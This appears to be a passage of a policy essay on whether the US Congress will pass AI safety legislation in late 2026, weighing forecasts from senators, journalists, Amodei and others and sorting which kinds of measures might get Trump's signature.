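*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. On 15 September, Stanciuc reported that members of both parties had told the Associated Press that no AI legislation would advance. Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, listed other things Congress hadn't finished, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Talks on the senators' bill had stalled by the end of the month.

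The election made some observers more hopeful. On 6 November, Reuters reported that any AI bill would be unlikely to pass under Trump, but Mills said in the same article that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate". He cited the chance of a crisis and the must-pass bills. Later in November, Transformer also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but noted that it would still need Trump's signature.

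In December, Amodei expected the next few months to be "an intense time for AI legislation". Nuala O'Connor, an AI governance specialist and former senior lawyer at Walmart, told Newsweek that AI companies should expect some action on safety and start "building out their internal controls now". She expected limits aimed at particular harms, such as product liability and export controls, and doubted there was a legal mechanism for an industry-wide pause. Congress could create one. On 4 December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that one Republican backer for SAFE "does not equal passage" but was a start.

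None of these forecasters gave a probability, which makes it hard to say later who was right. Some also have reasons to sound confident, since Amodei is lobbying for a law and Mills advises investors who want to know about surprises. Opinions in this field can also go out of date quickly. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recalls that its author complained in the summer of 2025 that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight", and that the deal to stop states from regulating AI collapsed less than 24 hours later.

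What counts as legislation also matters. Mills would be right even if Congress only wrote the White House accord into law, but Wiener would still be disappointed. A duty to report incidents, more money for CAISI or testing rules for military suppliers could each attract the Republicans they need, and Trump could describe any of them as guardrails. He is much less likely to sign a bill requiring a licence for every frontier model, and even less likely to sign a cap on computing power, unless something frightens him or a quarter of Senate Republicans.
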